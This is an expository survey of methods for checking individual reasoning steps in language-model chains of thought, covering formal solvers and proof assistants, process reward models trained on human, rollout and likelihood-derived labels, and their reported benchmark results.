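The step "Fae is a carnivore" becomes Carnivore(fae). A solver, such as the widely used program Z3, checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. To test whether the step follows from the premises, the solver checks them together with the step's *negation*, ¬Carnivore(fae). The rule applied to Fae yields Carnivore(fae), which contradicts the negation, so the formulas cannot all be true. The step must therefore be true if the premises are. A second test uses the step itself instead of its negation to check whether the premises contradict it.

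| Step | Premises with the step's negation | Premises with the step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fae is a carnivore. | impossible | possible | follows |
| Fae is not a carnivore. | possible | impossible | contradicted |
| Fae is a mammal. | possible | possible | undecided |

If a checker adds a false step such as "Fae is not a carnivore" to the premises, they become inconsistent. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so the solver would then accept any later step. The checker can avoid this by keeping contradicted steps out of the premises.

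The simplest checker for a GSM8K step such as "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" is a calculator. It evaluates the left side, gets 9 and accepts the step. It also accepts "14 − 4 = 10" from the faulty solution, although Janet has 9 eggs left. To catch that mistake, the checker also needs the facts of the question: laid = 16, eaten = 3, baked = 4 and left = laid − eaten − baked. The claim left = 10 contradicts these facts.

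Correct arithmetic can also produce the wrong quantity. In an example from Ling and colleagues, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, then receives 27 pennies and another 19. The question is how many pennies she has now. ChatGPT converted the quarters into cents, writing 10 × 25 = 250 and 250 + 17 = 267. Both equations are correct, but the answer is the number of penny coins, 17 + 27 + 19 = 63. Ling and colleagues' premise check missed the error, and a calculator would miss it too. A solver would catch it only if the formal translation of the problem counted pennies as coins, and a model that misread "pennies" while solving the problem could easily misread it again while translating.

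### A solver for ordinary prose

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to chains of thought about logic, medicine and tax law. A language model translates each step into a formula, adding new terms to the formal vocabulary when needed. If repeated attempts fail, VeriCoT labels the step *untranslatable*. Otherwise, Z3 checks the formula against the statements established so far. If they contradict it, VeriCoT reports a *contradiction* and does not add the step to them.

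If the step is undecided, the language model proposes missing premises from the question, a source document or common knowledge, and Z3 tests whether the step then follows. If it doesn't, the step is *ungrounded*. Most chains depend on such unstated premises. When Feng and colleagues turned this stage off, the share of chains that passed on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, fell from 45% to 3%.

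The table shows results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing the translation. The last column follows from the published pass rates and accuracies.

| Dataset | Chains that pass | Right answers among passing chains | Right answers among failing chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic) | 45% | 94% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25% | 84% | 80% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15% | 87% | 79% |

Feng and colleagues' claim that passing VeriCoT's check strongly predicts a correct answer holds for the logic problems but not for biomedicine, where a chain that passes is only about four percentage points more likely to reach the right answer than one that fails. In both biomedicine and law, most chains with correct answers fail the check. These figures are based on final answers, so they don't measure how many wrong steps VeriCoT finds.

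### Failed proofs, wrong steps and faulty translations

When a formal check fails, the step may be wrong, the proof may lack a premise, or the translation may be faulty. The first two are easy to confuse, as an example in the VeriCoT paper shows. A step claims that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 years old in 2023. To support it, VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. According to Feng and colleagues, if the step had put the limit at 15, the solver would have reported a contradiction with this premise. But a limit of 15 is consistent with the premise, so the solver would find only that the step doesn't follow from it, which is also the result when a premise is missing.

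The premise that Charlie is no older than 18 does not contradict the altered step, which says he is no older than 15. The altered step is wrong, because someone born in 2005 is 17 or 18 in 2023, but proving that takes another premise that sets a minimum age. Without one, the step is classed as ungrounded, as a true step with a missing premise would be. Ungrounded steps were the most common type of failure in the VeriCoT tests, so most of its rejections do not prove that a step is false.

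A faulty translation into formal language can make a true statement unprovable. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives an example in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of 3 or more. The Lean code in the example uses the type ℕ for a, b and c, which in Lean includes zero. The formal statement is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it can't be proved, and a failed attempt to prove it isn't evidence about whether Fermat's theorem is true.

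A mistranslation can also turn a false step into a provable formula. The proof checker cannot detect this because it checks the proof against the formal statement, not the original sentence. To interpret a rejection, a reader should first check the translation, then test whether the premises contradict the step or only fail to prove it.

### Training labels from formal problems

One way to avoid the translation problem is to start with formal problems. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, do this to produce training data for step checkers. In their method, FoVer, language models write solutions in formal notation, and a formal tool labels each step. Z3 checks the logic problems, and Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checks proofs of answers to word problems.

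Isabelle normally stops at the first error. To test one step on its own, Kamoi and colleagues replace the proofs of all the other steps with the keyword "sorry", which makes Isabelle accept a claim without proof. The labels therefore record whether each step is valid.

The word problems were translated into formal ones, and the step labels remain correct even when the translation is bad. In one published example, the formal assumptions add "2010 − 2022 + 2005" to a man's age, which makes him more than 2,000 years old. Isabelle accepts the step that repeats this sum and rejects the next step, which replaces it with 83. Both labels are correct for the formal problem, although it badly misrepresents the original.

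The dataset has 40,000 steps, split equally between logic and word problems, and half of the steps are wrong. Kamoi and colleagues used it to train two small models to mark steps as correct or incorrect, then tested them on ProcessBench using the steps up to the first error. They measured AUROC, the percentage chance that a checker scores a random correct step higher than a random wrong one, so guessing scores 50. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B from 67.4 to 77.3 and Qwen2.5-7B from 75.9 to 85.8. These scores are not comparable with the ProcessBench F1 scores. They also compare each model only with the same model before this training, so they don't show whether formal labels are better than human ones.

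Formal training can make a checker too strict. One solution rounded 245/45, or 5.444…, to 5.44 in an intermediate step. The Llama model scored the step 1.00 before this training and 0.68 after it.

Pisano and Navigli get their labels from planning puzzles. At each position, a program tries several random moves, grades them using a planner that finds optimal solutions, and turns them into English with templates. It then makes an optimal move and repeats until it reaches the goal. This produced 984,974 graded steps from 14,714 problems in 11 kinds of puzzle, without sampling from a language model.

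Template sentences don't read like real reasoning, so Pisano and Navigli mostly combined them with two existing datasets, PRM800K (labeled by humans) and Math-Shepherd (labeled using rollouts). They also continued training Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, already a strong step checker, on the puzzle data. The table gives average F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Starting model and other training data | Without puzzles | With puzzles |
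|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd | 30.4 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K | 60.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PRM800K | 46.9 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 73.6 |

The paper's reported improvement of 13.4% is the average of the four relative gains, and most of it comes from the weakest checker, which improved by 45%. The strongest checker's score hardly changed in mathematics, but its average F1 in other subjects rose from 28.2 to 31.8 on MR-Ben, another benchmark for locating errors. On a kind of puzzle left out of the training data, its score rose from 17.3 to 90.3. A checker trained on the puzzle data thus learns to judge puzzles very well, but much less of the skill carries over to reasoning in ordinary prose.

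### Errors in research mathematics

In research mathematics, a wrong step can spread from one paper to another. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts presenting an unreleased model's progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. In premise-graph terms, one manuscript had a native error and the other two inherited it. Retraction Watch also reported that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts and that some of the changes repaired proofs.

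About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. A complete Lean proof would have exposed the sign error, since Lean rejects a proof if any step fails. By then, writing such a proof no longer required specialist skills. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how mathematicians can use AI to verify their own papers.

A paper's Lean code may not cover its main result. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counted about 38 for which the code doesn't state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't establish the conjecture. OpenAI had not presented the code as covering every main result.

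Even when the code does state the main theorem, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, includes a warning that people still need to check this. Checking can be a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and in November 2026 Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked the most intricate ones. In Xena's view, the best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded.

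## Step checkers trained on human labels and sampled continuations

A process reward model (PRM) is trained on many labelled steps so that it can score new ones directly. It doesn't need a reliable translation of each step, as formal checks do, or a long written response for every chain, as the best judge models do. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) instead gives a whole solution one score for how likely the final answer is to be right.

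The hard part of training a step checker is getting the labels. This section mostly covers labels from people and from rollouts, but formal tools can also supply them, as in the work of Kamoi and colleagues. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses only outcome labels, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels.

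### How a PRM scores steps

A PRM starts as an ordinary language model. In the design that Gadetsky and colleagues describe, a program inserts a special marker after each step. At every position in the text, the model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, which a language model normally uses to predict the next token. At each marker, a small added network called a *classification head* turns the hidden state into two scores, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". The softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Some PRMs have no added network and instead use the probabilities that the language model gives to two label words.

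Let ri be the probability that step i is correct. The process reward model (PRM) reads from left to right, so ri depends only on the question and the steps up to i. The PRM scores every step in one pass over the chain, without generating any text.

Training adjusts the model to reduce the *cross-entropy* between its scores and the step labels:

−Σ [vi log ri + (1 − vi) log(1 − ri)].

If the PRM gives a step a score of 0.9 and the step is true, the penalty is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the step is false, the penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Confident mistakes therefore receive the largest penalties. Many training sets leave out the steps after the first error.

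The predicted first error is the earliest step whose score falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a four-step chain with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.60 has its predicted first error at step 3. For PRMs with graded scores, Zheng and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench and use it on all four parts. This slightly favours these PRMs on GSM8K, because the same chains are used for both tuning and testing.

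The scores also give a probability for each possible location of the first error:

P(first error at step j) = (1 − rj) × r1 × r2 × … × rj−1.

In the example, step 3 has a probability of 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.68. The probability of no error is the product of all four scores, about 0.10.

### Labels from people

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained an early PRM on human labels. Annotators checked model solutions to GSM8K problems against reference solutions and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that said something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before the mistake was labeled "correct", and the mistake and every step after it were labeled "incorrect". In the duck-egg solution that starts with 17 eggs, all five steps would therefore be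 labeled incorrect, even the one that gives the right price.

After cleaning, the dataset had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. Uesato and colleagues then sampled 96 solutions to each test problem and used the PRM to choose among them. The final answer was wrong for 14.1% of the problems, compared with 14.8% when an ORM chose and 22.3% with a majority vote. Among chosen solutions with the right answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step with the PRM and 4.4% with the ORM, a difference well within the disagreement between annotators. On these easy problems, step labels added little beyond outcome labels. The ORM's predictions agreed better with the step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on, although this may be specific to GSM8K.

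Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, made the same comparison with harder problems and many more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Annotators chose one of three labels for each step:

- *Neutral* steps are correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify.
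- *Positive* steps meet the same standard and also make progress towards the solution.
- *Negative* steps are all the rest.

Annotators labelled even a true step negative if it was unreasonable or hard to verify, so the labels measure more than correctness. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because a reference solution might have biased them towards one method. For most of the data, they stopped labelling at the first negative step.

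Lightman and colleagues mainly gave the annotators solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. As a result, only 14% of the labelled solutions end in the right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct. In a simulation where a large PRM replaced the annotators, random selection needed about 2.6 times as much data as this kind of selection.

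The PRM chose one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems left out of the training data. Its choice had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems, and it outperformed both an ORM and majority voting however many solutions it had to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

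The ORM had been trained on different solutions, so this wasn't a clean comparison of step and outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large PRM to provide either step or outcome labels. Step labels gave better results at every training set size. But all these tests measure whether a PRM can pick a solution with the right final answer, not whether it can locate a wrong step.

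### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps using sampled continuations instead. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. A language model called the *completer* continues the solution from each step N times. The step's *soft label* is the fraction of these continuations that end in the reference answer, and its *hard label* is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

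Suppose that five of eight continuations reach the answer. The hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.625, with a standard error of

√(0.625 × 0.375 / 8) ≈ 0.17.

The true chance of success could easily be 0.5 or 0.75. Halving the standard error would take four times as many continuations, or 32 for a single step.

Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step to label about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. To check the method, they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations, the hard labels were right for 86% of the steps. Accuracy fell when they sampled more continuations, because there were more chances to reach the correct answer from a wrong step. If a completer recovers from a wrong step once in 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success in N continuations is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 19% for four continuations,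 34% for eight and 56% for 16.

The labels were also much worse when the completer had not seen the test questions in training, so rollout labels are least reliable on unfamiliar problems.

The resulting PRM was still useful for choosing answers. Given 256 solutions by DeepSeek-67B to each of the 500 MATH problems, it chose a correct solution for 47.0% of the problems, compared with 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for majority voting. It also did better on MATH than a PRM trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their dataset being four times as large and to a mismatch between the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K and the open models' solutions in the test.

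### Finding the first error by halving

Testing every prefix is wasteful if the aim is only to find the first error. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, use a binary search instead, as part of a method called OmegaPRM. Take an eight-step chain with a wrong final answer, and suppose the first error is at step 7:

1. The completer continues from step 4. Some continuations succeed, so the search treats steps 1 to 4 as correct.
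2. It continues from step 6. Some continuations succeed again, which leaves steps 7 and 8.
3. It continues from step 7. None succeeds, so step 7 is the first error.

The search tests three prefixes, which takes 24 rollouts at eight per prefix. Testing the prefixes that end at steps 1 to 7 would take 56. For a chain of M steps, the number of tests grows with log2 M instead of M.

The saving depends on the assumption that no continuation from a faulty prefix succeeds. Suppose the first error is at step 3, but one of the eight continuations from step 4 recovers from it. The search then moves to the second half of the chain and never rechecks the first half, so it marks a later step as the first error.

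OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree and starts new searches from them. It prioritises rollouts that reach a wrong answer from a prefix with a high success rate, since these contain mistakes the completer could have avoided. Luo and colleagues obtained 15 million labels this way, compared with 200,000 when they used the same amount of computation to test every step. They trained their PRM on 1.5 million of the 15 million.

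The paper reports that a version of Gemini Pro improved from 51% to 69.4% on the 500 MATH problems. Most of this gain comes from voting over 64 solutions, which reaches 67.2% without a PRM. Weighting the votes with a PRM trained on PRM800K gives 67.6%, so the 69.4% reached with OmegaPRM's labels is about two points higher than either result.

### Success and correctness

A rollout label estimates the probability that a particular completer will reach y* from the prefix. Changing the completer can change this probability without changing whether the step is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) therefore distinguishes a PRM, which judges the current step, from a *value model*, which predicts future success. Training on rollout labels produces something closer to a value model.

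The difference leads to two kinds of wrong label. A capable completer can reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Given "The ducks lay 17 eggs", it may reread the question, use 16 and get the correct answer of $18, so the wrong step receives a high label. A weak completer can fail after a correct step. If it solves a hard problem from a correct prefix only one time in ten, all eight continuations will fail with probability 0.9^8, or 43%, and the correct step gets a hard label of 0. Sampling more continuations makes the second error rarer but the first more common.

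Using a stronger completer doesn't reliably bring rollout labels closer to human labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard rollout labels from seven completers with the human labels in PRM800K and found agreement of 61.0% to 66.5%. Labels from the largest completer, with 32 billion parameters, matched the human labels on 63.1% of the steps, compared with 65.5% for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters.

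PRMs trained on these labels learn the same mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, a solution factors 10101 into 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A PRM trained on rollout labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. In another solution, it gave 40.3 to a step that correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) used a PRM to decide which partial solutions to extend. This took more computation than choosing among complete solutions and worked no better. The PRM's scores were poor estimates even of the chance of success, especially many steps before the final answer.

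### Comparing the sources of labels

Zhang and colleagues compared the label sources by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on four sets of labels. The judge's labels and the second set of rollout labels cover the same solutions. The table shows F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Source of labels | Training examples | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
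| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Rollouts (new data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |

Human labels gave the best average score with the least data. The new rollout labels did better on GSM8K, where a completer rarely fails after a correct step. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on these rollout labels wrongly reported an error in 46% of the error-free chains, compared with 14% for the PRM trained on human labels. We would expect this if the completer often failed after correct steps on hard problems.

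The ranking reversed when the PRMs chose the best of eight solutions. The PRM trained on the new rollout labels picked a right answer 65.9% of the time on average, compared with 65.3% for the judge's labels and 64.9% for the human labels. These differences are small, and a plain majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. But the reversal makes sense, since a PRM can do well on this test by predicting which solutions have the right answer, even if it overlooks wrong steps.

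ProcessBench contains 521 chains that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. In these chains, predicting whether the answer will be right does not help find the error. Averaged over the four subsets, the PRM trained on human labels located the error in 38.2% of them, while the one trained on Math-Shepherd data located it in 3.8%. Zhang and colleagues also found that four public PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions, so these PRMs were acting partly as ORMs.

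Their remedy, *consensus filtering*, keeps a solution in the training set only if a judge model (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and the rollouts place the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 examples passed. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the filter to a larger dataset and released two PRMs. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has an average F1 of 73.5, and the 72-billion-parameter version has 78.3. On chains that reach a right answer despite a wrong step, the smaller PRM located 53.9% of the errors and the larger one 58.1%. The smaller PRM also outscores the judge that filtered its data, which has an F1 of 61.2. Judges and rollouts probably make different mistakes, so requiring them to agree removes many mistakes of both kinds.

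It is unclear how much of the improvement over human labels comes from filtering, because the amount of data also changed. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter PRM was trained on 1.8 million examples, about seven times as many as PRM800K provided, and attributes the higher score to the larger dataset.

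Researchers also disagree on whether soft or hard labels are better. Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference before filtering and a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. They argue that a soft label below 1 on a correct step makes it harder for the PRM to tell correct steps from wrong ones. In their tests, the best rule was to label a step wrong only if all eight continuations failed.

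The source of the labels also affects how to combine step scores into a score for the whole solution. If a PRM is trained on human labels, the product of its step scores estimates the probability that every step is correct. Rollout-based scores already estimate the chance of reaching the correct final answer, so multiplying them counts the same risk several times. If three steps each score 0.6, the product is 0.22, although the estimated chance of success after the third step is still 0.6. Zhang and colleagues got better results with rollout-based PRMs by using only the last score.

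### Correcting noisy labels

Xie and colleagues published a method in January 2026 that keeps the sampled continuations but corrects their labels in two stages. In the first, a judge model checks whether a later step in each successful continuation explicitly corrects the step being labelled. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. For example, a continuation that replaces 17 eggs with 16 would no longer be evidence that "The ducks lay 17 eggs" is correct.

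This doesn't help with correct steps that a weak completer failed to build on, because it's unclear from a failed continuation which step was wrong. The second stage therefore uses the PRM itself, which scores every step in the training data after training on the corrected labels. If a score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, it replaces the label, and training starts again. Xie and colleagues ran three rounds, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1.

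With 128,000 solutions as training data, the average F1 on ProcessBench was 30.4 for the original rollout labels, 44.3 after the judge's corrections (closer to 47 if calculated from the published accuracies) and 57.4 after the second stage. The score for the step that treats 481 as prime fell from 88.9 to 35.8, and the score for the correct base-3 conversion rose from 40.3 to 89.1. The final PRM still reported an error in 38% of the Omni-MATH chains that had none.

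In the second stage, the PRM can overwrite correct labels with its own errors if it makes the same mistake consistently. Xie and colleagues argue that few wrong labels remain by then, so a strong disagreement more likely means that the label is wrong. But when they used the same completer and judge as for the training data to label PRM800K, about 31% of the labels still disagreed with the human ones after the judge's corrections. The higher ProcessBench scores suggest that the method helps anyway.

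### Rollout successes as counts

The small number of rollouts is another source of noise. If five of eight continuations succeed, ordinary training on soft labels treats 0.625 as the exact target, although another eight might have given 0.5. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang et al., May 2026) trains a PRM called BetaPRM on the counts themselves. For each prefix, BetaPRM outputs a mean μ, which estimates the chance of success, and a concentration κ, which expresses how reliable that estimate is.

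The two numbers define a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the possible values of the true success rate. Its usual parameters are α = μκ and β = (1 − μ)κ. If K of N continuations succeed, the model gives that result the probability

P(K) = C(N, K) × B(K + α, N − K + β) / B(α, β),

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from N and B is the Beta function. Training raises the probability of the counts observed in the data. An additional penalty discourages a high κ when μ is far from K/N.

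The standard deviation of the estimate is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). If two prefixes both have a μ of 0.625, but κ is 4 for the first and 99 for the second, their standard deviations are about 0.22 and 0.05. An ordinary PRM would give both the same score, without indicating that the first estimate is much less certain.

Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on mathematics problems with images, using training data with 16 continuations per prefix. They trained four base models and had each choose among 16 solutions, penalizing solutions with many uncertain steps. Final-answer accuracy was on average 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with a standard PRM. For two of the models, they also used the reliability estimates to stop sampling early or to restart from a doubtful step. This cut generated tokens by 17% to 34% and slightly raised accuracy.

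Error detection hardly changed. On VisualProcessBench, which has human step labels, BetaPRM's F1 differed from the standard PRM's by −0.6 to +1.2 points. This is unsurprising, because counts address only the random variation from having few rollouts. Even with unlimited rollouts, the labels would measure whether continuations succeed rather than whether the step is correct. If a completer always repairs a certain wrong step, BetaPRM should learn to give that step a high score and mark the score as reliable.

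### Beyond mathematics

Most PRMs are trained on mathematics and work less well in other subjects. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared plain majority voting with PRM-weighted voting on about 2,000 college-level questions in 14 subjects, using 16 sampled solutions per question. Weighting the votes with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM raised accuracy over majority voting by 4.8 points in mathematics but by only 0.7 points across the other subjects combined. The gains were 2.9 points in physics and 2.0 in chemistry, but only 0.4 in law and 0.2 in history.

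To train a PRM for more subjects, Zeng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B label about 84,000 chains. They gave it the right answer and detailed definitions of good and bad steps. When they checked 90 chains by hand, they agreed with 83% of the "no error" verdicts and 70% of the other verdicts. They estimate that about 75% of the chains have correct labels, close to the 80% they cite for PRM800K. When the prompt left out the answer and the definitions, agreement on the chains first labelled error-free fell from 83% to 7%.

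The PRM trained on these labels beat majority voting by 7.9 points in law, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM beat it by 1.3 in the same test. This suggests that the poor transfer is largely due to the training data. But the test only scores final answers, so it doesn't measure how well the new PRM locates wrong steps in a legal argument.

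## Inferring step correctness from the likelihood of the final answer

A rollout label estimates a prefix's chance of success from many continuations. But a language model also assigns a probability to any text, so a program can append the reference answer to the prefix and measure its probability directly. If the probability of "$18" falls when "The ducks lay 17 eggs" is added to the prompt, that step may be wrong. The simplest methods track this probability from step to step. Kim and colleagues instead use it to search for the set of true and false labels that best explains the reference answer.

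### The answer's probability after each step

*Think or Not?* (2025), a study of how efficiently models reason, shows the usual procedure. For each step i, a program joins the question, the first i steps and a short prompt for the final answer. The model then computes probabilities for the next token, which serve as probabilities for the options on a multiple-choice question. If the answer has several tokens, the program multiplies their probabilities. A chain of N steps takes N such computations, none of which requires the model to generate text.

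The distribution over the options has an *entropy*, −Σ P(a) log P(a), which is high when the options are about equally likely and zero when one is certain. *Think or Not?* defines a step's information gain as the fall in entropy, and adds a "targeted" gain that depends only on the correct option's probability. One gain can be positive while the other is negative. Suppose four options start at 0.25 each, and a step raises a wrong one to 0.85 and lowers the others to 0.05 each. The entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.85 bits, so the step looks informative, although the correct option has dropped from 0.25 to 0.05.

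*STEP* (2026) tracks the probability of the model's own final answer, so it doesn't need a reference answer. But a rising probability shows only that the model is becoming more likely to give that answer, which may be wrong.

### Information gain

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, use the reference answer. For them, the information gain of step j is

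log P(y* | x, z1, …, zj) − log P(y* | x, z1, …, zj−1).

If a step raises the probability of $18 from 0.2 to 0.5, its gain is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If the next step lowers the probability to 0.25, that step's gain is −0.69. The probabilities come from a *supervisor model*, which Ton and colleagues fine-tune to predict the reference answer from a partial chain. This training needs questions and reference answers but no step labels.

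The theory behind the method treats a chain as a series of basic operations, some of which the model never learned. Ton and colleagues assume that the output of a wrong operation carries no information about the correct operation's output. So once a chain reaches an operation the model can't perform, no later step adds information about y*, and the average gain is zero.

Real chains fit this only loosely. If the supervisor could solve the whole problem from the question alone, even correct steps would have no gain. The measure works because the supervisor is limited, but a near miss, such as 17 eggs instead of 16, can also give a limited supervisor some information about y*.

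In one test, Llama-3-8B received two numbers, x and y, both below 100,000, and had to calculate 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y. The table compares the information gain with the average score of an outcome reward model (ORM) and the share of successful rollouts, with Llama-3-8B itself completing the rollouts.

| Step | Llama's accuracy | Information gain | ORM score | Successful rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
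| 3x | 80% | 0.67 | 0.24 | 6.8% |
| 2y | 98% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 5.9% |
| 3x + 2y | 42% | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.07% |

Most failures came from adding a large number to a small one, so x and y alone largely determined whether the model would succeed. The ORM's score therefore stayed the same throughout, and rollouts from correct early steps usually failed at the sum. Information gain detected 51% of the wrong steps and flagged 2% of the correct ones, while rollouts detected 99% but flagged 86% of the correct ones. A stronger completer would probably have narrowed this gap, but Ton and colleagues ruled one out to keep the comparison fair.

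For GSM8K, GPT-4 wrote solutions in which every multiplication was wrong and everything else was right. Solutions were then selected so that those with wrong answers always contained both multiplication and subtraction, while those with right answers contained neither. The average information gain was 0.03 for multiplication and about 1 for each of the other three operations. The ORM gave low scores to both multiplication and subtraction, because they appeared only in solutions with wrong answers. Information gain was less reliable on individual steps, whose variation is hidden by averaging. It flagged 95% of the wrong steps, but also 62% of the right ones.

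The most realistic test used PRM800K, which has human labels and natural errors. The average information gain was 0.168 for positive steps, 0.058 for negative steps and −0.011 for neutral steps, which are acceptable but make no progress. Because even wrong steps made the right answer more likely on average, zero is a poor threshold for detecting errors. With a threshold tuned on held-out data and neutral steps left out, information gain classified 74% of steps correctly, compared with 69% for the ORM. It caught 84% of the wrong steps but also flagged 37% of the right ones.

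### Labels from falling confidence

Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, track a different probability. They train a verifier on outcome labels, so that its score f_t after step t estimates the chance that the chain will end in a right answer. They then calculate the relative change when the next step arrives:

Δ = (f_t+1 − f_t) / f_t.

If Δ is −0.5 or lower, meaning the score has fallen by at least half, they mark an error there and label everything after it wrong. A fall from 0.8 to 0.3 gives −0.625 and counts as an error, but a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 gives −0.375 and doesn't. Because the change is relative, a fall from 0.04 to 0.01 also counts, although the verifier's score was already close to zero.

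Lu and colleagues checked the method on calculation errors in GSM8K solutions, where the two sides of an equals sign don't match. At the threshold of −0.5, precision was 0.85 and recall was 0.90. At −0.9, precision rose to 0.94 and recall fell to 0.80. A calculator could also find these errors, so the test shows that the verifier's score responds to mistakes, but not that the method finds subtler ones.

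The main use of the labels was to train the verifier further. When choosing among five Mixtral solutions to each GSM8K problem, the outcome-trained verifier picked a right answer 74.9% of the time, and further training on the step labels raised this to 76.0%. The gain was only about 0.2 points for two other models. A verifier trained on the new labels alone did slightly worse than the original, which makes sense, since the labels came from the original verifier's scores.

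The method's main advantages are that it takes less computation than rollouts and can be used on more questions. Labelling a GSM8K solution meant processing about 127 tokens, compared with 2,808 for rollouts. Once trained, the verifier can label chains for questions that have no reference answer. Adding 7,000 such questions raised the accuracy for Mixtral to 78.2%.

### What a rise or fall can mean

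*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) shows that the reference answer's likelihood can be misleading on its own. Lee, Hong and Lee used an 8-billion-parameter model to label 80,000 solutions by comparing the log-likelihood of the reference answer with and without each step in the prompt. A process reward model trained on these labels had an AUROC of 41.9, worse than the 50 expected from guessing.

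A step can make the right answer more likely but raise the probability of a wrong answer even more. For example, a step full of dollar amounts might double the probability of "$18", the right answer, and quadruple that of "$20". Lee and colleagues collect several plausible wrong answers and subtract the average change in their log-likelihood from the change for the right answer. In this example, the score becomes ln 2 − ln 4, or −0.69, instead of +0.69. This correction raised the AUROC to 76.5, slightly above the 75.9 for a PRM trained on rollout labels.

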